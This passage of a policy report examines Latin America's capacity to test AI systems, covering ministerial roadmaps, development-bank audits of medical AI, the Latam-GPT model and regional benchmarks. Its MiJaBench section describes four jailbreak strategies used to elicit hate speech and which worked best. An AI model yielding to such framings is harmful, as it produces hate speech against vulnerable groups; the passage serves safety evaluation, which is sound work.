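Ministers may have designed the roadmap's study around this project, since they chose products partly by whether technical assistance was available. No published document seems to confirm this, and the purposes differ somewhat. A prefeasibility study examines whether a particular investment makes sense, whereas ministers wanted to gauge demand across the region.

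Computing capacity is very unevenly spread across Latin America. Índice Latam (2025), the Latin American AI index, lists more than 121,000 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) of high-performance computing in Brazil, 8,582 in Argentina and 7,235 in Mexico. The index puts Brazil's share of the regional total at over 90 per cent, but its figures for these three countries alone imply about 88 per cent, and including other countries would lower that share. A pooled programme that relied on existing supercomputers would therefore depend heavily on Brazil.

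Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, are spread more evenly relative to population. The index describes this as an opportunity for smaller economies such as Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia. Their distribution matters more for testing than total teraflops, because a supercomputer built for weather forecasting may have few suitable chips or no spare capacity.

Different types of test also need very different amounts of computing. The International Network's multilingual exercise used about 6,000 translated prompts. If each reply ran to 500 tokens, one model would produce 3 million tokens in total. The British institute's agents could use up to 50 million tokens on a single cyber task, almost 17 times as much. A regional team could run a Spanish safety benchmark on a few rented processors, but a serious programme of agent tests would need a reserved share of a large computing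 centre. A demand study that counted only the needs of researchers and companies training models would miss both kinds of testing.

Other bodies have since studied the region's infrastructure. SCALAC (2025), a regional association for advanced computing, published a report on existing infrastructure in October 2025. In May 2026, the Inter-American Development Bank published a broader study of AI and infrastructure, *Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026). The EU also has a project to promote shared high-performance computing with Latin American centres, including national laboratories in Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica. The project sheet from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, lists five main objectives, including training, scientific collaboration and new AI applications. Testing AI systems is not one of them, although the partner centres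 would be obvious places to host it.

### What the 2026–2027 roadmap adds

Like the first roadmap, the second has a 12-month horizon, so its deadline is around June 2027. If the Working Group keeps to its half-yearly reviews, the first is due about now, in December 2026. The main outputs in the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* entry are:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI;
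- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents;
- an open online course on gender and AI;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes.

Several items in the new roadmap continue themes from the first. Disinformation, gender and data all appeared in 2024, and the new roadmap again includes a study of computing infrastructure. The group may have returned to these themes because the earlier work went well enough to build on or because it was unfinished, and the public accounts do not show which.

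The data standard could be the most useful of these outputs for testing, depending on what it covers. Test sets from different countries are easier to combine if they use the same format and record where each item came from, who may use it and which variety of Spanish or Portuguese it contains. With that information, a team in Uruguay could reuse a set of Mexican medical questions and know which ones to rewrite. A standard that covered only data centres and connections between government databases would help far less. The standard would also need a section on keeping test questions secret, because developers can train a model on published questions, which makes its test results unreliable.

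A data sandbox is a controlled environment in which approved users can work with sensitive data, such as health records, without taking copies away. A regulatory sandbox is a related, supervised scheme in which companies try out AI products with guidance from regulators. In *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (2025), the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales found that Latin American governments are increasingly interested in regulatory sandboxes for AI. The study also discusses what limits these schemes should have and how they protect people's rights.

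Either kind of sandbox could support evaluation. Testers could use a data sandbox to check a diagnostic tool against real patient records from several countries without the records leaving each country's hospitals. In a regulatory sandbox, officials could see how a product behaved before its general release. But for data sandboxes, ministers have promised studies and workshops, which come well before an operating scheme. And companies in a regulatory sandbox would bring their own products, so the region would learn little about the large foreign models that most people use.

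### Could the disinformation specialists become a monitoring body?

The specialist group has the most practical job in either roadmap. It is meant to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. Because it will include technical experts and academics, it should have more people who can analyse data themselves than the subgroup planned in 2024, which was for national institutions.

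Monitoring disinformation is different from testing models. A monitoring team tries to find out how far material already in circulation, such as a fake recording of a candidate, has spread. This shows how much harm is occurring, but the team often cannot tell which model produced the recording. A testing team sends requests to known models under controlled conditions and can tell which of them complied, which gives a government something specific to raise with a developer.

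The group could combine them with little work. Before a national election, it could write 50 questions with official answers, such as the date of the vote and the documents a voter must bring. It could put each question to five popular chatbots three times, since replies vary, and have people check the 750 replies against the electoral authority's information. At two minutes a reply, this would take 25 hours. The group could then ask the same chatbots to write false notices about polling stations moving, and count how often they refused.

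Questions with official answers, such as the date of an election, are important here because the answers are easy to check. Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information produced by generative models. Software could not safely grade open-ended political claims by itself, and human graders might disagree about them.

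Even this modest test would require a mandate and resources that ministers have not announced. The group's task of producing evidence might be broad enough to cover tests of chatbots, but an explicit instruction would protect the work if a developer or government objected to the results. Neither the OECD nor SciDev.Net mentions paid staff, a budget or computing power for the group. Volunteers could mark 750 replies once, but they could not repeat the exercise for every election in the region and every new model version.

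Access would be less of a problem at first, because the group could use the same chatbots as the public. But it would need data from social media companies to trace how false content spreads, and an agreement with the developer to test a model before release. The Working Group's unclear legal standing could make both hard to get.

The group's independence may be harder to secure than its funding. Governments have a stake in elections, and some might prefer the group to study their critics' posts instead of their own. The group could reduce this risk by publishing its questions and grading criteria after each test and by letting its academic members release results without ministers' approval.

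The playbook could provide the missing procedure for acting on findings. It will presumably explain whom to alert about an incident and how to coordinate a reply. If it also required specialists to try to reproduce the false content with widely used models, each incident would serve as a small red-teaming exercise. The electoral authority could warn voters the same day, and the group could send the developer a record of the prompts that worked.

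### Does the programme leave AI safety out?

In February 2025, Levy Daniel praised the first roadmap for its specific, actionable terms but wrote that it did not address AI safety. She wanted regional initiatives to deal with harms already occurring in Latin America, such as misleading Spanish-language replies from AI models, and to take part in the international discussions defining safety standards. She also raised the possibility of regional AI safety institutes.

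Levy Daniel's criticism is overstated if safety includes documentation and impact evaluations, which she gives as examples of safety requirements in national bills. The first roadmap included a method for supervising compliance, reports on the Ethical Impact Assessment and a study of discriminatory AI in public security. She was right, though, if safety means checking what models do, because none of the eleven products would have detected the misleading Spanish replies she was worried about. The second roadmap comes a little closer to this through its work on disinformation, but it contains no commitment to test a model.

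Federico Lecumberry, who sits on the steering committee of the Latin American AI institute Kiphu, considers regional agreements fundamental because AI is a geopolitical issue, but he complains that the Santo Domingo agreement omits the word "sovereignty". His complaint points to a related weakness. The omission would matter little if the planned products built up the region's own knowledge. The data standard and the specialist group might do so, but a course or workshop can easily rely on material from elsewhere. In November, most of the region's governments accepted digital sovereignty as an aim of the Ibero-American alliance, Diario Libre reported, so the word has not generally fallen out of favour with them.

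Others in the region see the process more favourably. A regional position paper from Globethics (2026), an organisation that promotes ethics in education and policy, counts the ministerial roadmap as part of a "solid foundation" for AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. UNESCO wants the second roadmap judged by how many countries turn it into concrete national policies.

There is a good argument for UNESCO's measure. Regional agreements have no enforcement mechanism, and Levy Daniel warned that a new administration may disregard what the last one signed. She contrasted Brazil, which appeared to favour regulation, with Argentina, whose government was holding back from it to attract investors. A national law is harder to abandon than a ministerial declaration, and only national authorities can order a ministry to stop using a faulty system.

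Simply counting policies is a weak measure because the total would include Peru's law, which requires so little. Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO specified policies that "improve AI governance", so the agency might leave such a law out. But someone would then have to judge whether each policy had improved anything, and for rules about AI systems that judgement eventually depends on how the systems behave. UNESCO could also count the public AI systems that someone other than the supplier had tested before people started using them.

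## What have the development banks' AI programmes built?

Governments own development banks and use them to finance projects in member countries. Two of these banks run AI programmes across Latin America and the Caribbean: the Washington-based Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and CAF, which also helps run the ministerial process as part of its secretariat. The IDB's programme has produced tests of working AI systems with published results, which the ministers' roadmaps lack. One system screened patients for eye disease in Mexico, and the other warned Brazilian hospitals about patients whose condition was getting worse. Neither was a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots.

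### How a bank supports an AI project

A bank's simplest instrument is technical cooperation, usually a grant for advice, studies, training or a pilot. The bank agrees a plan with a government or another partner, and an executing agency spends the money and reports back. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Carrasco, Narita and colleagues) sets out such a plan for the RAI 4 Growth project. Of the US$3.2 million budget, US$1.7 million comes from IDB Lab, the bank's innovation laboratory, and the rest is counterpart funding. Adigital, a Spanish association for the digital economy, runs most of the work. Before receiving its first payment, it had to submit a purchasing plan and appoint a manager and a coordinator. In the third year, it must evaluate how selected pilots have affected the people they were meant to help.

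Other regional grants are smaller. The IDB's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative* (2023) had a budget of US$150,000 and has closed. The IDB's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) has US$650,000 for work on governance, data, infrastructure and skills. Another project has US$500,000 for regulation, pilots and training, according to the Early Warning System's *Accelerating AI Adoption in Latin America and the Caribbean*. The four budgets total US$4.5 million, spread over several years and many countries, while Australia's small AI safety institute has several times as much.

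Loans can be much larger, but a government has to request and repay them. A loan for hospitals or digital services can include AI systems, and the government can ask for money to test them as part of the project. The World Bank's *LAC AI Accelerator* is meant to help governments and other teams check whether their proposed uses of AI work before anyone commits long-term finance. Each check covers one application in one setting, so another country would not learn from it how the underlying model behaves.

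The IDB also has a funding instrument for regional public goods, which are goods or services that several countries produce and use together. A shared set of test questions in Spanish and Portuguese would fit that description. It is unclear whether the IDB has ever used the instrument to pay for AI testing.

### From a request to a result in Jalisco

The IDB launched fAIr LAC in 2019 to promote responsible AI in the region, and later set up local hubs in Jalisco, Montevideo, San José and Bogotá. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023) describes a project at the Jalisco hub from beginning to end.

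1. The state government's AI directorate and health ministry were interested in software that could detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Only 6 per cent of Mexicans with diabetes get a referral to an eye specialist, although they should have an examination every year.
2. The hub judged the idea feasible and began planning in July 2020. Its partners were the IDB, the state government, the Tecnológico de Monterrey and the innovation agency C Minds. The health ministry chose three clinics in Guadalajara.
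3. A research ethics committee approved the protocol. The team then realised that it had not properly settled who was legally responsible for the project or who would store the data, so it set up a committee of four experts in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance.
4. Between August 2021 and March 2022, clinic staff photographed the eyes of 1,053 patients. The photographs went both to the software and to specialists from the state's college of ophthalmologists, who made the diagnosis.
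5. The team compared the software's answers with the specialists' and commissioned a study of the costs and benefits of expanding the scheme.

The team used EyeArt on patients instead of the state's existing models, which had been trained on public data from other countries. EyeArt is a commercial system with US regulatory approval, and it cost about US$9 per diagnosis. The team mainly wanted to find out whether the software would refer the same patients to hospital as the specialists.

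| | Specialists: refer | Specialists: do not refer |
|---|---|---|
| **EyeArt: refer** | 286 | 190 |
| **EyeArt: do not refer** | 20 | 557 |

EyeArt therefore flagged 286 of the 306 patients who needed a referral (93 per cent) and cleared 557 of the 747 who did not (75 per cent). Of the 476 patients it flagged, 40 per cent did not need a referral. This is reasonable for a screening tool, because an unnecessary appointment does less harm than untreated eye disease, but the extra referrals would add to the workload of specialists who are already scarce.

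The 93 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because much of EyeArt's success came from recognising unusable photographs. Only 54 of the 306 patients had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced grades. Another 187 had photographs that the specialists could not grade, and 65 were in the category for a missing eye. EyeArt gave the correct grade to 36 per cent of severe cases and 46 per cent of proliferative ones. It may still have referred many of the others under the wrong grade, but Tejerina and colleagues do not give a separate referral rate for the 54. They praise the software's grading at every level in their summary but admit in their results chapter that it was deficient.

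The project also cut the average wait for a diagnosis from 14 days to one or two. But only 129 of the 241 people the team referred to the public hospital kept their appointments, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

The cost-benefit study projected benefits of 324.6 million pesos over ten years against extra costs of 34.2 million, a ratio of 9.5 to 1. It assumed that an organised programme in seven clinics would reach 91 per cent of the target patients, compared with 36 per cent under the existing system. Most of the projected gain therefore depends on reaching more people, which requires cameras, staff and invitations as well as software. The ratio is evidence for organised screening but does not show how much the software adds.

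### Auditing a hospital warning system in Brazil

An algorithmic audit examines a system already in use, including its data, accuracy and effects on different groups. The best-documented example from fAIr LAC is the IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021), an audit by the consultancy Eticas. Laura is a private Brazilian system that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. It uses vital signs, age, sex and details of the patient's stay, and shows staff a high, medium or low risk. By the time of the audit, it had analysed more than 8.6 million consultations in 40 clinics and hospitals.

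Earlier studies had measured Laura's overall accuracy but not compared its results across social groups. The auditors interviewed the developers and hospital staff, used their answers to suggest where bias might arise, and compared the system's predictions with actual outcomes for patients of different ages and sexes.

The auditors paid particular attention to false negatives, patients who deteriorated although the system had not flagged them. These were fairly rare, at roughly 5 to 8 per cent, but the rate was highest among women. The auditors expressed the differences as ratios, where 1 means parity, and treated anything above 1.25 as a warning sign. The ratio was 1.43 for women aged 18 to 39 and 1.32 for women aged 40 to 59, differences that average accuracy alone would not have shown.

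The auditors recommended telling hospital staff that Laura underestimates the risk for younger women. They also advised the developers to recalibrate the model, especially around the threshold for classifying a patient as high-risk. The audit covered version 1.0, which dates from 2017, and the company was already changing its approach. Anyone using a later version would need a new audit to know whether it still underestimates the risk for younger women.

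The IDB turned this kind of work into advice for governments. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022) recommends auditing a system at the end of a limited pilot and regularly after that. For example, it recommends starting a system for allocating social benefits in a small city, where a mistake affects fewer families. It advises officials to base the level of scrutiny on how often a system could go wrong, how serious the consequences would be and whether some groups would suffer more than others.

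His most useful advice is that a government should secure the right to audit before it buys, because some companies resist audits, especially if the findings could become public. The contract should not limit the number of audits, and it should give the government access to the source code and technical documents. In Chile, a project supported by IDB Lab has worked on similar rules for public purchasing. The purchasing agency ChileCompra wants AI purchases to take bias reviews into account, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. The project also worked with Chile's transparency council on a guide, for which it surveyed more than 800 public bodies about the algorithms they use.

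### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

Laura was a relatively easy system to audit. Its makers were partners of fAIr LAC and volunteered it for the audit, as the IDB explains on its blog. It had one purpose, so the auditors knew what counted as a mistake, and hospital records showed what happened to each patient.

A language model differs in all these respects. Its developer may be a foreign company with little reason to answer questions from a small country's ministry. People use the model for homework, medical advice, software and fraud, so testers have to choose which uses to examine. Testers can check hospital records to see whether a patient deteriorated, but they have no existing record of whether a reply about tax or medicine was acceptable, so somebody has to write the criteria and grade the replies.

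Contract terms written for older software would only partly help. A ministry can learn little about a language model from its source code, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. And a local firm that sells the ministry a chatbot built on another company's model cannot hand over that model, because it does not own it. A better contract would give the ministry test accounts, warning before the underlying model changes, and permission to publish its findings.

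The Jalisco project offers a more practical precedent. The team used local photographs and local ophthalmologists to judge a foreign commercial product entirely by its answers, without needing access to its inner workings. A regional body could test a public chatbot the same way, replacing the photographs with a set of questions and the ophthalmologists with teachers, lawyers or doctors. This would work for open-weight models and any others already on the market, but not for unreleased ones.

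### fAIr LAC in 2026

fAIr LAC has continued, although much of its recent work is for companies. In 2023 the IDB (2023) relaunched it as fAIr LAC+, a "one-stop-shop" for advice, training and tools. The bank promised pilots, sandboxes and a network of centres of excellence in AI research. A network of that kind could have brought together the staff for a regional testing programme, but it is unclear how far the bank got with it.

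Before the relaunch, fAIr LAC ran pilots on pupils who repeat school years in Uruguay and on document checks at Colombia's social welfare agency. The IDB lists both on the initiative's website. According to Carrasco and colleagues, fAIr LAC also helped Uruguay with its AI strategy for digital government and Colombia with an ethical framework for AI. Published results as detailed as those of the Jalisco and Laura studies are harder to find for these projects. The IDB also sought a contractor for *Developing and testing an evaluation model for data-driven and AI products*. The title suggests a reusable method, but the outcome is unclear.

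The initiative's main product for companies is a self-assessment. The first version, the IDB's *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* (2021), helps entrepreneurs look for errors, bias and discrimination in their own products. ConnectAmericas' *Update and technical improvement of the self-diagnosis tool "fAIr LAC 3S"* (2026) shows that in April 2026 the bank was looking for a firm to upgrade the online tool, now called fAIr LAC 3S. The new version is to use generative AI to write recommendations for each company, after a one-month trial with real firms.

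A self-assessment can remind a small company to check its training data, but it relies on the company's own answers. A developer who has never compared results for men and women may honestly report no problem. IDB Lab's *fAIr Tech Radar*, an index of how responsibly organisations use AI, relies on surveys and so has a similar limit.

RAI 4 Growth, which is paying for the upgrade, should go further. The IDB's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024) lists it as approved in September 2024 and still under way. The work is planned to take 36 months, so it should run until about September 2027. Just over half the budget is for tools, services and certificates, including audits for bias and accuracy. The plan's target is 400 certifications or tests with start-ups and small companies.

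Running those tests could train people in the region to evaluate AI products, and the companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate. But the target counts tests and certificates together, and a certificate for transparent documentation is a much weaker result than a measured error rate. The project would help other testers most if it published its methods and results for each kind of product.

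### CAF's support for policy and computing

CAF has put more of its effort into policy and infrastructure. It has supported Colombia's AI policy since 2019. In December 2021, it announced that it was backing a mission of international experts to plan how the government would carry out that policy (CAF, 2021). Sandra Cortesi of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center led the mission. The IDB and the World Bank also supported it, so the banks can share a project when a government wants them to.

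CAF also works with the Organization of Ibero-American States on AI for managing education in Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay. Their agreement provides for a regional report and, according to CAF (2025), continues work from 2022. Four countries using AI for similar tasks would be a good group for a shared test, for instance to check whether a system that identifies likely dropouts works equally well in rural and urban schools. Such a test would be an addition to the agreement, which aims to make education management more efficient.

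CAF's studies for a network of AI centres could lead to an investment, but the studies do not provide computing capacity. The bank has also helped fund Latam-GPT, a language model for the region.

### Plans for shared computing with Europe

The EU-Latin America and Caribbean Digital Alliance has similar ambitions. The EU, its member states and 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries founded this voluntary partnership in 2023, and four more countries have since joined. Officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups met in Santiago in November 2024 and drew up a list of possible activities, the Alliance's *Operational takeaways on AI*. The list includes a proposed "AI and Supercomputing Network".

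The activities under that heading are policy talks, training, a yearly school for young researchers, exchanges and joint research projects. Participants also proposed study visits and workshops on setting up shared machines. The activities are non-binding and include no commitment to buy a computer or reserve time on one. It is unclear whether the alliance has installed any shared machine since then.

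Most of the machines in the plan that already exist are in Europe. They include LUMI, a shared supercomputer run by a consortium that includes ten European countries. A Latin American version would need similar agreements on who pays, who gets computing time and who may see sensitive work. Restricting access to sensitive work matters for testing because evaluators may have to keep their questions secret from other users, including AI developers.

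Brazil's limited role is a weakness. It has most of the region's supercomputing capacity, and its science ministry expressed interest in the training and study visits. But Brazil is not listed as interested in the talks on investment, the joint research projects or the workshops on shared infrastructure. Mexico, which also has large machines, is not listed as interested in any activity, although several of its computing centres belong to the regional network SCALAC, which wants to take part. A shared machine could be set up without either government, but it would have to rely on new equipment or on the smaller centres elsewhere.

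Participants also wanted to cooperate on regulatory sandboxes, mainly by training officials to run them and setting one up in Central America. These activities appear under the heading "testbeds for AI systems", which suggests something closer to evaluation.

### What the banks have supplied

Measured against the six requirements, the banks have contributed most to methods and least to access.

| Requirement | What the banks have supported | What a regional testing body would still need |
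|---|---|---|
| Mandate | National AI policies and ethical frameworks | An instruction from governments to test models |
| Skilled staff | Consultants and temporary project teams | Permanent evaluators |
| Computing power | Studies for AI centres | A reserved share of a working machine |
| Access to models | Tests of systems with willing owners or commercial access | Agreements with developers of general-purpose models |
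| Test sets and methods | Audit guidance, self-assessments and two detailed evaluations | Tests of language models in the region's languages |
| Route to decisions | Advice to system owners and work on purchasing rules | A procedure for acting on faults in widely used models |

Staffing is the hardest need for a bank to meet with short grants. The Jalisco team rented its cameras and brought in temporary workers, and it had more trouble finding AI specialists than doctors. Tejerina and colleagues recommend paying everyone on such a project a fixed salary instead of relying on interns or unpaid help. But people who have learned to evaluate a system will still leave when the funding ends unless a government or university is ready to employ them.

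## What can Latam-GPT and Latin American benchmarks measure?

Researchers at Latin American universities and research centres already build and test language models. Their largest joint project is Latam-GPT, an open-weight model that CAF helped to fund. Other teams have written benchmarks that measure what models know about the region, whether they repeat its stereotypes and which groups their safeguards protect. A shared testing programme could draw many of its test sets and some of its staff from this work, but its dangerous-capability evaluations would have to come from elsewhere.

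### Who built Latam-GPT, and from what

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT. The center launched the model in Santiago on 10 February 2026, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), but outside developers could not download it until 1 June. CENIA intends it as a foundation for other products, so a ministry that wants a chatbot has to build one on top of it.

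The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, which the American company Meta released in 2024. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's replies. The team trained it further on about 297 billion tokens of text, a step called continued pretraining, and then fine-tuned it on examples of instructions and good replies. These details come from the model card, the description published with the model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The card lists Spanish, Portuguese and English as the supported languages.

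More than 75 institutions helped gather the text, which covers 20 countries and territories. It includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. The partners include the Vía Libre Foundation and the National University of Córdoba, both in Argentina, according to Intelligent CIO LATAM. Other counts are lower. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) gives 33 institutional alliances, and TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) gives about 60 institutions from 15 countries. The counts may differ because some cover only formal agreements and others include everyone who donated text.

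Adapting an existing model required much less computation than training a new one. Florez (2026), who heads the project's pretraining team, compared the two in the presentation *Latam GPT* using a standard rule that the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

- Continued pretraining on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or 1.26 × 10²³ operations. Florez estimated the cost at $360,000.
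- Training a new model of the same size on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1.2 million.

He calculated that 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips could do the first job in six days and the second in 39. Both figures assume the chips run close to their theoretical maximum speed, which they rarely do.

CENIA put in about $300,000 and CAF committed $250,000, according to Rivero. The University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, also invested $10 million in a supercomputing centre that can train large models. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud service, where Latam-GPT already runs. The credits pay for computing and running costs until February 2027. Latam-GPT therefore depends on two American companies, Microsoft for its cloud service and Meta for the Llama licence, whose terms still apply.

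### What Latam-GPT gained and lost

CENIA released Latam-GPT without test results and promised a technical report "soon". Without waiting for the report, language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo compared the model with three other open-weight models in a June paper, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (Araujo, 2026). One was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the model Latam-GPT was built from. All the tests were in Spanish, and higher scores are better.

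| Test | What it measures | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | Latin American culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | Understanding of emotions | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

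CENIA's team created both cultural tests. It generated CHOCLO's questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For Trueque, it cleaned and filtered questions and answers from six months of online chats with Latin American users. Latam-GPT's lead on CHOCLO is small but unlikely to be chance, because the test has 104,847 questions. On Trueque, Latam-GPT beat Llama by only 13 questions out of 500, and another run could reverse that result. Gemma, a newer general model less than half Latam-GPT's size, easily beat both models.

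Compared with Llama Instruct, Latam-GPT gained a little regional knowledge, but its loss of general ability was much larger. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns from new data. Florez presented evidence for this, showing that accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 73 to 63 per cent during further training. His team tried to limit the damage by slowing the learning and repeating scientific material. Araujo could not establish whether the loss came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because CENIA has not released the version between the two stages.

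He suggests that the regional data and tests may last longer than the model, since any developer can use them to improve or check a newer one. A testing body could also use CHOCLO to choose between commercial chatbots for a museum or a school, even if nobody in the region used Latam-GPT.

### Has anyone tested Latam-GPT's safety?

CENIA does not appear to have published any safety tests or red-teaming of Latam-GPT, and Araujo did not test for harmful behaviour. In the model card, the developers leave evaluation, filters and usage policies to whoever builds a product with the model. They also warn against using it without extra controls in health, education, finance, justice or public safety.

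There are two reasons to check Latam-GPT's safeguards soon. First, Meta does most of its safety training on the Instruct version of its model, but the team started with the base version, so Latam-GPT did not inherit that training. Second, Florez's presentation lists a third stage, alignment, in which developers train a model to prefer better replies to worse ones, but the model card for version 1.0 describes only the first two stages. The fine-tuning data may have included examples of refusing harmful requests, but the developers do not mention any.

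The model's small audience limits the immediate harm. Its Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed 891 recent downloads in July 2026. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it, so a later, safer version will not replace every copy.

Running the tests on Latam-GPT would be cheap, though it would mean renting several large chips, because the weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory. Researchers in the region have already written a suitable safety benchmark in one of the model's main languages.

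### MiJaBench and the groups that safeguards protect

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) introduced MiJaBench, a safety benchmark in English and Portuguese. The team works at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil and had Brazilian public funding. They built the benchmark to test whether a model that refuses to produce hate speech about one group also refuses to produce it about another.

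They wrote the prompts with the help of a language model, in four steps.

1. They took 2,000 hateful statements about each group from existing collections. The English collection covered 13 groups and the Portuguese one nine, for a total of 16 different groups. They used original Portuguese material because insults often lose their meaning in translation.
2. They generated 8,400 short scenarios, from historical scenes to science fiction, in which to place the statements.
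3. They applied one of four jailbreaking strategies. A prompt might give the model a fictional role, disguise the request in another language or format, break it into logical steps, or present the hateful claim as an exercise in reasoning.
4. A large Qwen model combined the pieces into a request. The team told it to treat the prejudice as an established fact, because an open question would let the tested model reply with a polite correction.

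The researchers discarded 39 faulty prompts and ran the remaining 43,961 through 14 models, which produced 615,454 replies. Twelve of the models were open-weight versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, ranging from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were closed.

Three language models graded each reply as safe or harmful, and the majority grade was final. A reply counted as harmful if it gave the user what they asked for, even with a warning attached. Brito and colleagues call the share of safe replies the defence rate. To check the models' grading, three human experts graded 2,112 replies. The majority vote matched the experts' grades 91.3 per cent of the time in English and 89.6 per cent in Portuguese.

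A single model's defence rate varied by up to 42 percentage points between groups. The table gives the average difference from a model's overall rate, in percentage points, for the groups in both languages.

| Group targeted | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Indigenous people | −2.1 | −1.1 |
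| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

In both languages, models gave Black people the most protection and people with disabilities the least. Brito and colleagues attribute this to safety training that follows the most prominent debates in the United States. Their explanation is consistent with the finding that models protected Mexicans well but not Chinese people, although both are common targets of xenophobia. The researchers did not examine the training data, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

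The jailbreaking strategy mattered even more. Across the models, the defence rate in English was about 39 per cent for disguised requests and only 7 per cent for hateful claims presented as logic. The scenario's setting made almost no difference.

These results come from deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would see hate speech. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The tested models are several generations old, and anyone choosing a chatbot today would have to rerun the test.

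### What an average hides

The figures for Qwen-3-32B show why a government should ask for results by group. If a ministry sent the model 100 of the English prompts about each of the 13 groups, the rates that Brito and colleagues measured imply roughly these results.

| Group targeted | Prompts | Safe replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| People with physical disabilities | 100 | 8 | 92 |
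| People with mental disabilities | 100 | 7 | 93 |
| The other ten groups together | 1,000 | 162 | 838 |
| All groups | 1,300 | 208 | 1,092 |

The overall defence rate is 16 per cent. If the ministry set a minimum of 15 per cent, the model would pass, although it produced harmful text in more than nine out of ten attacks on people with disabilities.

The average also depends on which prompts the testers choose. If 80 per cent of the prompts targeted Black people and the rest targeted people with physical disabilities, the same model would score 26.4 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent if the proportions were reversed. Two countries could therefore publish very different national figures for the same model.

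Changes in the overall figure can also mislead. If the developer raised the rate for Black people from 31 to 57 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall figure would rise from 16 to 18 per cent, and officials might report that the model had become safer for everyone. Setting a minimum rate for the worst-protected group would avoid this, but testers would need enough prompts about each group to measure its rate reliably.

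Larger models had larger gaps between groups. The smallest Qwen model's overall refusal rate was only 2 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter version reached 16 per cent mostly by protecting some groups better. This is partly because a model that refuses almost nothing can't treat groups very differently.

A small model can still protect different groups fairly evenly. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, did so and had a higher overall defence rate (36 per cent) than GPT-4o mini (28 per cent). Brito and colleagues then trained it further on pairs of safe and harmful replies, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its defence rate for that group still rose from 32 to 73 per cent. They did not check whether it also began refusing harmless requests.

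Florez listed this kind of training as Latam-GPT's third stage. CENIA could first run the 17,980 Portuguese prompts through the model to find where it is weakest. At the benchmark's limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, the replies would total at most 37 million tokens, fewer than the British institute allowed an agent for a single cyber task.

### Benchmarks for Spanish

Several projects cover Spanish, which MiJaBench does not. The broadest is La Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models led by SomosNLP, a community of Spanish-speaking language technologists. Its first version has 66 datasets and results for 50 models (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, *La Leaderboard*, 2025). Thirteen research groups donated most of the data. The contributors come mainly from Spain but include universities in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay.

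The tests cover reasoning, mathematics, medicine, law, summarising and other skills. Most are multiple-choice, and the organisers adjust those scores for guessing. With four options, for example, a model that gets 62.5 per cent right receives half marks, because that is halfway between chance (25 per cent) and a perfect score. Native speakers wrote or checked every dataset, and just over half of the datasets were originally written in the language they test.

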